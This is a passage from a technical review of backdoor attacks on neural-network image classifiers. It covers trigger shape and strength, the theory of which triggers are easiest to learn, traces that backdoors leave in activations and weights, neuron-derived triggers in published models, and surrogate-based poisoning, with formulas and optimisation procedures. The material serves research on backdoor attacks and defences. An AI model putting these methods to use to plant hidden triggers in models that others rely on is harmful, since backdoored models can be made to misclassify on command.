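Both the small patch and a pattern blended into the whole image failed after shrinking and flipping because every poisoned training image showed the trigger in exactly the same form. The patch's small size was not the cause, since the blended pattern did just as badly, with success rates of 1.8% after shrinking and about 1% after flipping. Varying the trigger's position and scale across the poisoned images made the backdoor much more tolerant of such changes.

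Photographing a trigger changes it in similar ways, because the camera's distance and angle affect the trigger's position and size in the image. A later version of the same work, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), argues that standard attacks will therefore fail on photographed objects. However, the BadNets attack worked on a photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note on it, possibly because the stop signs in the training photographs already appeared at many sizes.

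Training on photographs of the real object is another way to deal with this, but takes more poisoned data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that real objects worked well as triggers when the attacker controlled 15% to 25% of the training data. Digital patches can succeed with 0.3%. The success rate fell as one trigger, a black earring, moved off the face, but it stayed high under several kinds of image degradation, including some that visibly lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

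### Spreading the trigger over many pixels

An attacker can change many pixels slightly instead of changing a few strongly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, added a random pattern in which every value goes up or down by the same small amount. The attack success rate was close to 100% on three datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. However, their attacker is a cloud provider who also trains the model.

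They also argue that such a trigger becomes more effective as images get larger. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a filter in the network has a positive weight wherever the pattern raises a value and an equal negative weight wherever it lowers one. If the pattern changes N values by m each, its contributions all add up, and the filter's output rises in proportion to m × N. Ordinary differences between images partly cancel out. If they are independent from one value to the next, with a standard deviation of σ, their total grows only in proportion to σ × √N. The signal therefore exceeds the ordinary variation by a factor of

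m × √N / σ

With m = 2/255 and σ = 0.25, the ratio m × √N / σ is 1.7 for a 32 by 32 image and 12 for a 224 by 224 image. The trigger's ℓ2 norm, m × √N, can be large even when its ℓ∞ norm is tiny, so the trigger can still be easy to detect with the right filter.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, used faint whole-image triggers on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave every class its own trigger and achieved success rates of up to 91.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, or about two poisoned images per class. To limit visibility, they aimed to keep the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) at 30 decibels or more. At 30 decibels, a pixel value typically changes by about 8 steps out of 255. On a 224 by 224 image, that gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12, more than twice that of the white 3 by 3 patch on black, but the change is hard to see because it is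 spread thinly across the image.

Some faint triggers are less efficient. Abad and colleagues also tested WaNet and SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the best success rates were 59% for WaNet, 90% for SSBA and 99% for a patch. At 0.5%, WaNet reached only 12% and SSBA 50%. These experiments used the same mostly fixed networks as before. Both triggers also vary from image to image, so the network cannot add up the same set of changes each time, as it could in the calculation above.

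### Which patterns are easiest to learn

The calculation assumed that pixel values vary independently, but in real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Images therefore differ a lot in overall brightness but very little in, for example, the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern. A trigger that resembles the checkerboard should be easier to distinguish from ordinary variation.

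Wang, Kundu and colleagues proved a version of this. They consider two classes and a trigger η (eta), a fixed set of changes that the attacker adds to an image. Under their assumptions, and if the trigger is long enough relative to the distance between the class averages along its direction, the model's expected error on triggered images is at most

r/ρ + C × (h/ρ)^α

Here r is the model's expected error on data like its training set, ρ (rho) is the poisoning rate, and C and α are constants that depend on how one measures the error. The trigger affects the bound through h, the probability that a clean image differs from its class average along the trigger's direction by more than a quarter of the trigger's ℓ2 size. If clean images rarely vary that much in that direction, h is small and so is the bound.

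Suppose the trigger has an ℓ2 size of 8 and clean images follow a normal distribution along its direction. Then h is 4.6% if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.006% if it is 0.5.

If the images in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution with the same covariance, the best trigger of a given ℓ2 size points in the direction where clean images vary least. Its size must grow roughly as √(ln n), where n is the number of training images. If clean images do not vary at all in some direction, as in the always-dark corner of an MNIST digit, a trigger of any size works there.

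The theorem also requires that the poisoning rate stay fixed as the training set grows, and that the learning method be flexible enough to learn the poisoned data about as well as it would learn clean data. The guarantee applies to large training sets, so it does not give the number of poisoned images a particular attack needs.

The experiments support the theorem less strongly than they appear to. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, the best trigger pointed in the direction of least variation, but that direction was also at right angles to the line between the two classes, so either property could explain the result. The researchers also found that WaNet and two other attacks concentrate their changes in low-variation directions more than BadNets does, and took this as support. But Tajalli and colleagues found that BadNets is at least as successful as those attacks, so the comparison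 does not show that low-variation triggers are easier to learn.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues provide a better test in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026). Their theory covers linear classifiers when the number of pixel values and the number of training images are of similar size. It assumes two normally distributed classes and a trigger almost unrelated to the difference between them. For the squared loss, they prove that the direction in which the data varies least is again the best. They then trained ResNet-18 on only two CIFAR-10 classes with triggers in many directions, and the low-variation ones were the most effective, which supports the result in a real network.

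They also found that a stronger trigger is not always better. They kept the trigger's strength at test time fixed and varied its strength in training, α. (This α is unrelated to the constant in the earlier formula.) For the squared loss, the classifier's response to the trigger direction is approximately

A × α / (B + C × α²)

where A, B and C depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the penalty on large weights. The response rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C), and then falls.

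Suppose the trigger has to add 5 to the target class's score for the network to fit the poisoned images. At a training strength of 1, this requires a weight of 5. At a strength of 5, a weight of 1 is enough, and training is unlikely to increase it much further. With that weight, if the attacker can only manage a strength of 1 at test time, the trigger adds 1 to the score instead of 5.

ResNet-18 showed the same rise and fall with a 2 by 2 patch, and clean accuracy increased with the strength of the training trigger. These results are consistent with the brightness experiment, because the test trigger there presumably became brighter along with the training trigger. They also fit the 2017 result in which noise that was faint in training worked much better when the attacker made it stronger at test time.

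In theory, fine patterns spread across the image make better triggers than solid patches, at least for a given ℓ2 size. However, blurring, printing or photographing an image tends to remove such fine detail.

### Traces in the image, the activations and the weights

A trigger that is hard to see may still have a large effect inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026 with ten attacks, four datasets and three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG16 and the transformer ViT-Small). They ran most attacks at two poisoning rates. Their main comparison uses 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models.

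They call a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour a footprint, and look for it in three places. For the image, they use ten measures, including those described above. For the activations, they test whether poisoned or triggered images form a separate group in the penultimate layer. For the weights, they look for unusually sensitive channels. One measure of this sensitivity is trigger-activated change, which they count as a property of the weights even though computing it requires activations. Another, UCLC, is computed from the weights alone and gives an upper limit on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input.

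The table gives each attack's average footprint. The researchers ranked the models within each dataset on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the smallest footprint.

| Attack | Trigger | Image | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | reduced colour depth | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
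| Adap-Patch | several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | blended picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BadNets has a fairly small footprint in the image and a large one in the activations and weights. The researchers describe the footprint of BadNets and Blend together as "low-mixed" in the image and "high" in the activations and weights. For the weights, "high" fits BadNets much better than Blend.

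The image score also doesn't show that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ rank the attacks differently. On Imagenette, the BadNets patch had the smallest ℓ1 of the three, at 73, compared with 151 for BppAttack and 1,620 for Blend. But it had the largest ℓ∞, at 0.88, compared with 0.20 for Blend and 0.02 for BppAttack.

The researchers introduced a measure called TUP to find channels that both respond to the trigger and can strongly affect later layers. For each channel, they divide the trigger-activated change in the backdoored model by the change that the same trigger causes in a clean model, then multiply by UCLC. They divide because a large trigger changes activations even in a clean model. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the average TUP in the last convolutional layer was 16.2 for BadNets and 3.7 for Blend, although Blend's ℓ1 was 17 times as large. The BadNets patch changes less of the image, but the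 network's learned response to it is more concentrated.

When the researchers reduced the BadNets poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3%, trigger-activated change rose on all four datasets, including from 3.9 to 8.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 21 to 39 on Tiny-ImageNet. Retraining the same attack with different random seeds typically changes this measure by about 17%, so these two increases are probably real, but the smaller ones on the other datasets could be due to chance.

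Across the ten attacks, a smaller footprint in the image went with a slightly larger one in the weights. The rank correlation within each dataset averaged −0.28. This is weak evidence of a trade-off. The attacks differ in many ways besides trigger size, and in some the attacker controls the training or edits the finished model. The study did not gradually shrink a single patch and measure the effect on the network, so it cannot show that making a trigger smaller increases its footprint in the weights.

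A small footprint can also mean that the attack failed. BppAttack's trigger-activated change on Imagenette was only 0.39 at the lower poisoning rate, but its success rate was 1%. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without the models whose success rate was below 60%. The attacks with the smallest footprints were still BppAttack in the image, Adap-Patch in the activations and Grond in the weights. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on one measure. In a mathematical model of wide networks, a trigger can work well while the curvature of the loss around a triggered image, which is one of the trigger's traces, almost disappears.

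The evidence on patches is stronger for activations than for weights. BadNets images also formed a clearly separate group in VGG16, and by one of the two measures they formed a less distinct group in ViT-Small. The weight measures do not apply to transformers, and the researchers computed them on VGG16 for only three attacks, none of them BadNets. On ResNet-18, they retrained BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack with five random seeds and three target classes, and the order of the four attacks by TUP was the same every time.

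UCLC is the only one of these measures that a defender could compute from a suspect model alone, and it barely distinguished BadNets from a clean network. On CIFAR-10, its highest value was 6.6 for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with 6.1 without a backdoor.

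## Deriving a trigger from the neurons of a known model

An attack needs fewer poisoned images if the network already responds strongly to the trigger, as in Chen and colleagues' test with a cartoon and random noise. They found the better pattern by trying both. An attacker with a copy of the network can instead calculate a pattern that strongly activates a chosen neuron, use it as the trigger, and retrain the network slightly so that a high activation in that neuron raises the target class's score.

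Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced this method in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. In their example, the trigger raises a neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, and retraining increases the neuron's weight for the target class from 0.5 to 1. If the neuron feeds directly into the class scores, the extra weight adds 5 to the target's score when the trigger is present and 0.05 when it is absent. With softmax, this multiplies the odds of the target class against any other class by about 148 on a triggered image and 1.05 on an ordinary one.

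If the pattern raises the activation only from 0.1 to 0.2, retraining would have to increase the weight by 25 to add 5 to the target's score. That would also add 2.5 to the target's score on every ordinary image, multiplying the target's odds by 12, and the network would probably mislabel many of these images.

### A neuron with six pixels

In a simple example, a neuron outputs the weighted sum of six pixels, whose values range from 0 to 1 and all start at 0.5. The output is highest when pixels with positive weights are set to 1 and pixels with negative weights are set to 0. Each of these changes from 0.5 raises the output by 0.5 × |w|, where w is the pixel's weight.

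| Pixel | Weight | Better extreme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.025 |

Moving all six pixels adds 1.025, which raises the output from 0.225 to 1.25. The first two add 0.80, or 78% of that increase. Including the other four would triple the size of the trigger to gain the remaining 22%.

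This ranking is exact because the neuron is linear. Each pixel contributes its weight times its own change, regardless of the other pixels, so the best trigger of two or three pixels is always the two or three pixels with the largest gains. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to a neuron in a network's first layer, setting each value under the trigger mask to its upper limit if its weight is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

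Ranking the pixels by weight alone also assumes that they all start at the same value. If pixel 1 were already at 0.95, raising it to 1 would add only 0.045, less than pixel 3 adds. Each pixel's average starting value matters as well as its weight when the trigger has to work on many images.

### Why the ranking is only approximate in a deep network

Most neurons replace a negative sum with zero, and many add a constant first. Suppose the neuron above adds −1. With all pixels at 0.5, the sum is −0.775, so the output is 0. Moving only pixel 1 raises the sum to −0.325, and moving only pixel 2 raises it to −0.425, so the output is still 0. Moving both raises the sum and the output to 0.025, but neither pixel would seem to matter if they were tested one at a time.

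In a network with several layers, a pixel's best value can depend on the other pixels. For example, two neurons in one layer and a third in the next can compute the absolute difference between two pixels. If both pixels are at 0.5, the output is 0. Raising either one to 1 increases the output to 0.5, but raising both leaves it at 0. The output is largest, at 1, when one pixel is 1 and the other is 0.

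In a deep network, the attacker therefore replaces the fixed weights with the gradient, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as each pixel changes. One backward pass gives this rate for every pixel. The gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the attacker adjusts the pixels slightly, recalculates the gradient and repeats. This procedure, called activation maximisation, usually finds a strong pattern, but not necessarily the strongest one. According to *TRIGS* (2023), researchers first used it to visualise what internal neurons respond to, and defenders now use it to search suspect models for triggers.

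### The attack on a published model

Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a trained network, alters it and publishes the new version. The attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights but has none of its training or test data.

This attacker edits a model as well as poisoning data, so the victim installs a network that already contains the backdoor. Success rates from these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well a poison-only attacker would do, since that attacker would have to derive the trigger from a surrogate model and leave the training to the victim.

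The attacker first chooses a trigger mask and then a neuron in one of the hidden layers. Liu and colleagues found that some neurons barely respond however long the optimisation runs. To avoid these, they add up the absolute values of the weights connecting each neuron to the previous layer and choose the neuron with the largest total. The six-pixel neuron would score 2.05. This total is a rough guide, since a neuron with large weights may still depend mostly on parts of the image outside the mask.

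The attacker then adjusts the pixels under the mask to minimise

cost = Σ (v_j − a_j(x))²

Here a_j(x) is the activation of chosen neuron j, v_j is the attacker's target value for it, and x is an image that is blank outside the mask. The attacker multiplies the gradient by the mask at each step to keep the rest of the image blank.

The attack can work even if the neuron doesn't reach its target value. In one of the paper's examples, the target is 100 and the neuron reaches 10, which is enough. Setting the target too high has much the same effect as maximizing the activation. With several neurons, the squared error gives more weight to those furthest below their targets. If two neurons have a target of 100 and are at 90 and 10, the second one's gradient counts nine times as much in the next step.

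Because the image is blank outside the mask, the optimisation finds a pattern that alone excites the neuron. On a real photograph, the rest of the picture also affects the neuron, so its activation may differ.

Retraining requires images, and the attacker has none from the original dataset, so Liu and colleagues generate one substitute for each label. For the face network, they start with the average of many faces from an unrelated public dataset and adjust its pixels until the network gives the desired label with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the person, but it works as training data. Smoothing out sharp differences between neighbouring pixels raised the backdoored network's accuracy on its original data from 69.7% to 71.4%.

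Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on two versions of every substitute image, one with its own label and one with the trigger added and the target label. This strengthens the path from the neuron to the target class and weakens other connections to that class, which keeps ordinary images from scoring too high for it.

The face network has 2,622 labels. On a laptop without a graphics processor, Liu and colleagues needed about 13 minutes to calculate its trigger, 5,000 minutes (three and a half days) to generate the substitute images and less than four hours to retrain it.

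### How well the attack worked

The researchers attacked four classifiers and a network that steers a car in a simulator. For the classifiers, they added the trigger to each network's original data and to similar data from elsewhere, then measured the attack success rate on each.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy after the attack | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Success, original data | Success, outside data |
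|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 75.4% | 2.6 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech | 96.0% | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Age from a photograph | 55.6% | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Attitude of a sentence | 75.5% | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% |

On the original data, Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 96.58% with the trigger and an average of 2.35% extra test error without it. Only the face and age networks classify photographs. The speech network classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and the fourth network takes text as input.

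For the face network, the outside data is an easier test of the trigger because it shows people who are not among the network's labels. The network doesn't classify strangers confidently, so the trigger can change its output more easily. In an earlier version of the attack, the researchers retrained the face network on a public dataset of strangers with the trigger added. The trigger then worked on 99% of those images, but on only 36% of the images of people among the network's original labels.

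They also tested whether the backdoor survives when someone adapts the network to a new task. They retrained the last two layers of a backdoored age network to recognise gender. It then classified 76.2% of clean images correctly, but only 56.0% of images with the trigger. A clean age network adapted in the same way scored 76.7% and 74.8%. The trigger did little harm to the network without the backdoor, which suggests that its effect came mostly from the retraining that planted the backdoor and not from the pattern acting as an adversarial perturbation. The paper does not report how often the trigger produces the target label in the face network before the backdoor is planted.

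*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examined several of the models that Liu and colleagues released. It averaged the last-layer weights for each class. In the face and speech networks, the target class's average was far above all the others, as one would expect if retraining strengthens the connections to that class. In the age network, the target's average had also risen, but it started unusually low, so it did not stand out.

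### Which neuron and which layer

Liu and colleagues tested their rule for choosing a neuron by comparing it with a random choice from the same layer of the face network. Optimising a trigger for each neuron raised the chosen neuron's activation from 0 to 107 but left the random neuron's at 0. After retraining, the chosen neuron's trigger worked on 91.6% of the original images, with a clean accuracy of 71.7%. The random neuron's trigger worked on 47.4%, with a clean accuracy of 57.3%. Another table in the paper lists a success rate of 86.8% for what appears to be the network retrained with the chosen neuron's trigger, which still leaves a gap of 39 points.

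If the random neuron's activation stayed at zero, its gradient was probably zero too, and the trigger would have remained close to the random pattern it started from. In that case, the experiment mostly compares an optimised pattern with an arbitrary one. It also used only one random neuron, so it is weak evidence of how much worse a typical neuron would be.

Using more neurons made the attack less effective. The success rate was 86.8% with one neuron, 81.3% with two and 53.4% with the whole layer. Clean accuracy was also almost 10 points lower with the whole layer than with one neuron. Some neurons are hard to excite, and exciting different neurons can require opposite changes to the same pixel. If a second neuron had a weight of −0.9 on pixel 1 of the earlier example, moving that pixel to 1 would raise the first neuron by 0.45 and lower the second by the same amount.

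The best layers were in the middle of the network. A neuron near the input depends on only a small patch of the image, so most of the trigger has no effect on it, and retraining from an early layer takes much longer. If the neuron is near the output, few layers remain to retrain, which makes it harder for the network to learn the trigger while keeping its normal behaviour.

### Size, transparency and shape

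Larger triggers worked better on the face network, whose clean accuracy before the attack was 78.0%.

| Share of the image covered | Clean accuracy after the attack | Success, original data |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 55.2% | 71.5% |
| 7% | 72.0% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 78.0% | 100% |

Retraining with the smallest trigger lowered the network's clean accuracy by almost 23 points. This is probably because fewer pixels excite the neuron less, so retraining has to change the weights more.

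None of these triggers is small by the standards of data poisoning. A square that covers 4% of an image is a fifth as wide as the image, while the largest square in Abad and colleagues' experiments covered 0.64%. Liu and colleagues show that a trigger derived from a neuron can work, but they don't show that such a trigger can be tiny.

Making the trigger more transparent also weakened it. The success rate was 98.8% for an opaque square, 86.8% at 30% transparency, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%, while clean accuracy stayed near 72%. The paper's summary lists the main face result as 95.5% at 70% transparency, which is hard to reconcile with the 36.2%. The other figures suggest that the main result used 30%.

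The main result used a trigger in the shape of the Apple logo. A square reached 86.8%, and a watermark spread across the whole image reached 59.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the watermark's lower result to pooling layers, which keep only the highest activation in each small region. Because the watermark is thin and spread out, the activations it produces are less likely to be the highest in their regions.

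Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, tried to make such triggers less visible. They start with noise over the whole image and choose the penultimate-layer neuron with the largest weight for the target class, so a high activation already favours that class before any retraining. They then minimise

(distance of the activation from its goal) + λ × (size of the trigger)

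where λ sets how much size matters. The two terms conflict, because a stronger activation generally needs a larger trigger.

To reduce the number of pixels, the researchers repeatedly optimise the pattern and then remove the pixel that contributes least. They estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its gradient by the change in its value. For the six-pixel neuron, this product is exactly the gain in the table, so pixel 6 would go first and pixels 1 and 2 would remain at the end. In a deep network, the gradients change with the pattern, so the researchers recalculate them after each removal. The procedure can still miss the best small set, because a pixel removed early might have become useful later.

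Li and colleagues report that retraining with these triggers took two or three passes through the data. In their other attack, which hides a text in the lowest bits of the pixel values, retraining took 11 passes with a long text and 300 with a short one. This fits the idea that a trigger needs less retraining if it already excites a neuron, but the hidden texts are much fainter, which could also explain the difference.

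### An arbitrary logo and the output neuron

An attacker might prefer to use an existing logo, which would look more natural than an optimised pattern. Liu and colleagues tested this on the face network, assuming that the attacker has part of the training data. They added an arbitrary trigger to the images and looked for neurons whose activation changed by more than a threshold on most of the images. This measure is close to what Zheng and colleagues later called trigger-activated change. Liu and colleagues then increased the weights from those neurons to the target class. Clean accuracy was 65%, compared with 75.4% in the main attack, and the trigger worked on 64% of the images, compared with 95.5%.

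They explain that an arbitrary trigger tends to affect many neurons slightly and none strongly. Suppose a logo raises 100 neurons by 0.1 each. Adding 5 to the target's score then requires increasing all 100 weights by 0.5. If those neurons average 0.5 on ordinary images, the new weights add 25 to the target's score even without the logo. Retraining could offset some of this by lowering other weights, but that would further disturb the network's normal behaviour.

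However, the two attacks differ in method as well as in trigger, because the researchers edited the weights directly for the logo but retrained the network for the optimised pattern. The random-neuron experiment is a better comparison because they retrained both networks, and it supports the same conclusion. In another test, they retrained the whole face network with an arbitrary logo, which also did worse than a trigger derived from a middle layer.

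BadNets succeeds with an arbitrary white square because the whole network trains on real images, so even the first layers can develop filters for the square. Liu and colleagues' attacker has only synthetic images and starts with an already trained network whose early layers stay fixed. Their result therefore does not show that arbitrary triggers are poor choices for data poisoning.

The other alternative is to optimise the pattern to excite the target class's output neuron directly. On the face network, this trigger worked on 18.7% of the original images and 39.7% of the outside images, while a trigger derived from a hidden neuron worked on 100% of both. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in both cases.

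Liu and colleagues give two reasons, one of which is that the pixels under the mask may have too little influence on the output neuron to excite it. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because the optimisation, run without a face in the picture, brought the output neuron to 0.987, close to its maximum of 1. When the trigger is on a photograph of someone the network knows, that person's features also raise the score of the correct label, and the network usually still picks that label.

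The second reason is that no layers come after the output, so the attacker has nothing to retrain and the pattern has to work as an adversarial example on the unchanged network. With a hidden neuron, retraining can increase the trigger's effect on the target class until it outweighs the effect of the face. The experiment does not show whether a pattern optimised for the output neuron would also work well if the attacker retrained the later layers with it.

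### Comparisons by other researchers

Later attacks on model weights also optimise a trigger for chosen neurons. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) does this before flipping bits in the memory that holds the weights. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) chooses a single weight, then generates a trigger that amplifies the input to it.

Rakin and colleagues also compared Liu and colleagues' attack with BadNets on VGG-16, a 16-layer network. On CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 99.8% of the time and Liu and colleagues' attack 93.7%, with about the same clean accuracy. On a dataset of house numbers, the success rates were almost 100% for BadNets and 75.5% for Liu and colleagues' attack, and the clean accuracies were 99.0% and 75.3%. But BadNets changed 11 million weights, while Liu and colleagues' attack changed only 5,120. That is the number of weights connecting 512 activations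 to ten classes, so Rakin and colleagues probably retrained only the last layer, which limits how much the attack can change the network's behavior.

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests the trigger itself more fairly. Both attacks start from a clean trained network and retrain it in a similar way, so they differ mainly in whether the pattern is fixed or optimised. Each result is an average over ten backdoored models. The optimised attack targets neurons that clean images rarely activate, which is a slightly different selection rule from the original attack's. The ImageNet test used ten classes.

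| Dataset | Trigger | Fixed pattern | Neuron-derived pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3, opaque | 94.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3, 80% transparent | 72.4% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 × 3, 80% transparent | 64.5% | 89.8% |
| ImageNet | 3 × 3, opaque | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | 7 × 7, 80% transparent | 11.4% | 11.6% |

Optimising the pattern added about 5 points when the trigger was opaque, and 19 to 25 points when it was faint and the images were small. These triggers cover less than 1% of the image, so the method can work at sizes far below those that Liu and colleagues tested. On the larger ImageNet pictures, both faint triggers did little better than chance. Another attack in the comparison, which adjusts the trigger and the network together, reached 96.6% on the same pictures, so a faint trigger of that size can work, but exciting a neuron and then retraining was not enough.

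The advantage also depended on the victim leaving most of the network unchanged. When the victim retrained only the final classifier on CIFAR-10, the faint neuron-derived trigger still worked 89.6% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the fixed one. When the victim retrained every layer, the rates were 27.1% and 30.4%. In another test, which used opaque triggers, the victim adapted a backdoored ImageNet network to CIFAR-10. The fixed pattern worked 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the neuron-derived one. Pang and colleagues suggest that a trigger optimised closely for one model and dataset tends to transfer poorly to others.

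## Choosing a trigger when the attacker can only poison data

A poison-only attacker has to choose the trigger before the victim's network exists, so the attacker measures the activations of a surrogate model instead and hopes that the trigger will also work on the victim's network.

A single neuron is then a poor guide, because a network trained from scratch starts with random weights. Channel 40 in the surrogate and channel 40 in the victim's network will usually respond to different things. But two networks that learn to distinguish frogs from trucks tend to pick up some of the same textures and shapes, so a trigger that relies on these shared features is more likely to work on both.

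Judging by its full title, which also mentions a network's activations, Na and Choi's (2022) *Extracting a Minimal Trigger for an Efficient Backdoor Poisoning Attack* addresses this problem directly. It is a four-page paper from the workshop *WDC@AsiaCCS 2022* (2022). Its bibliographic record has no abstract, and it is unclear from the title what "minimal" measures, which activations the method uses or how often the trigger worked. The case for using activations therefore has to rest on other studies.

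### Universal perturbations as triggers

To make a trigger from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a clean model on most images, the attacker trains a surrogate F_s on clean data and looks for the set of pixel changes δ that minimises

Σ L(F_s(x + δ), t), with no change in δ larger than ε

Here L is the loss, t is the target class, and the sum runs over images the attacker wants the victim's model to misclassify. The limit ε keeps the pattern faint. For a patch, the attacker changes only the pixels under the trigger mask.

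This method optimises the trigger for the surrogate's output rather than for a hidden neuron. Liu and colleagues had little success with a trigger optimised for the output, but they calculated it on a blank image and had no later layers to retrain. Here, the attacker optimises the trigger over real photographs, and the victim's training can strengthen the network's response to it.

In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) tested such triggers with clean-label poisoning. On CIFAR-10, they added a whole-image pattern to 500 images of the target class, or 1% of the training set. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim's network, the attack success rate was 82% on ResNet-18, 96% on VGG11 and 94% on MobileNetV2. These rates are averages over 24 pairs of source and target classes and count only images from the source class, so they describe a narrower backdoor than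 one that works on every class.

On MNIST, the attack's average success rate over all 90 pairs of source and target digits was 79%, but the trigger made the network label only 25% of 3s as 1s. Lederer and colleagues suggest that the attack fails when the target class's real features are easy to learn. That explanation fits the weight formula for clean-label poisoning. When they also adjusted each poisoned image individually, the success rate rose to 91–99% on CIFAR-10 and to 97% on MNIST.

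They then compared an optimised patch with an ordinary colourful one, using the same patch size (8 by 8 pixels), surrogate and method of adjusting the poisoned images for both. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Network | Ordinary patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.4% | 95.9% |
| VGG11 | 25.3% | 97.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.0% | 41.7% |

The average gain of 46 points is the most direct measurement of what a surrogate can add to a patch. However, some of the gain may not come from poisoning. The optimised patch is an adversarial pattern, so it may also fool a clean network, and the 46 points are not corrected for that effect. The patch is also large, covering 6.25% of the image, about ten times the area of the largest square in Abad and colleagues' experiments. Lederer and colleagues' ResNet-18 models classified only about 84% of clean images correctly, compared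 with 92% to 95% in other studies, so the gain could be different on a fully trained network.

### Does the trigger transfer?

The victim may use a different architecture from the surrogate. Lederer and colleagues tested every combination of their three networks, using the whole-image trigger and individually adjusted images.

| Surrogate | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: VGG11 | Victim: MobileNetV2 |
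|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.7% | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| VGG11 | 77.0% | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.4% | 77.5% | 98.5% |

Most combinations worked well, but the attack from MobileNetV2 to ResNet-18 failed about two times in three. The attacker could not have predicted this by testing the trigger on another MobileNetV2, where it succeeded 98.5% of the time.

These experiments also assume that the attacker has the victim's whole training set. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) considers a victim who combines data from several sources, only some of which the attacker can see. The attacker may have very few images, images of only one class, or images from a different kind of source than the rest. Patches and blended patterns became less effective under these limits. The researchers think this happens because the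 network learns from everything in a poisoned image, including the object. If all the poisoned images are trucks, for example, the network may learn that a square on a truck means "airplane", and a square on a frog will have less effect.

A universal perturbation remained more effective at low poisoning rates, but the researchers had calculated it with a surrogate trained on all the data. They instead used CLIP, a public network trained to match pictures with text. CLIP can classify images into any list of classes by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a frog", so the attacker needs only the class names and a few images. They report that their CLIP-based methods more than doubled the success of existing attacks in some settings. Some of those methods also erase ordinary features from the poisoned images, so the trigger may not account for all of the improvement. *Universal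 Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also assumes the attacker has only a public surrogate, such as CLIP or a pretrained ResNet, while the victim trains from scratch on images collected from the web.

### Matching activations in the penultimate layer

A surrogate can also help the attacker hide an arbitrary trigger. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* by Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), the trigger is a small square of random colours that never appears in the training data. The attacker uses the surrogate's activations to decide how to alter the poisoned images, but not to design the trigger.

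Suppose the attacker wants the network to label trucks with the trigger as dogs. They paste the trigger onto a photograph of a truck, s, to get T(s). Then they take a photograph of a dog, u, and change it slightly to produce an image z that minimises

‖f(z) − f(T(s))‖², with no pixel value in z more than ε away from its value in u

where f gives the activations in the surrogate's penultimate layer. To a person, z is still a dog, and its label is correct. To the network, it resembles a truck with the trigger.

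For example, suppose the penultimate layer has only three neurons. An ordinary dog produces the activations (4, 0, 0), an ordinary truck (0, 3, 0) and a truck with the trigger (0, 3, 2). The attacker alters the dog photograph until its activations are close to (0, 3, 2). When the victim trains the last layer, the clean trucks make the second neuron evidence for "truck". The altered photograph has about the same value for that neuron, so the network can fit its "dog" label only by making the third neuron strong evidence for "dog". A new truck with the trigger also activates the third neuron, so the network labels it a dog.

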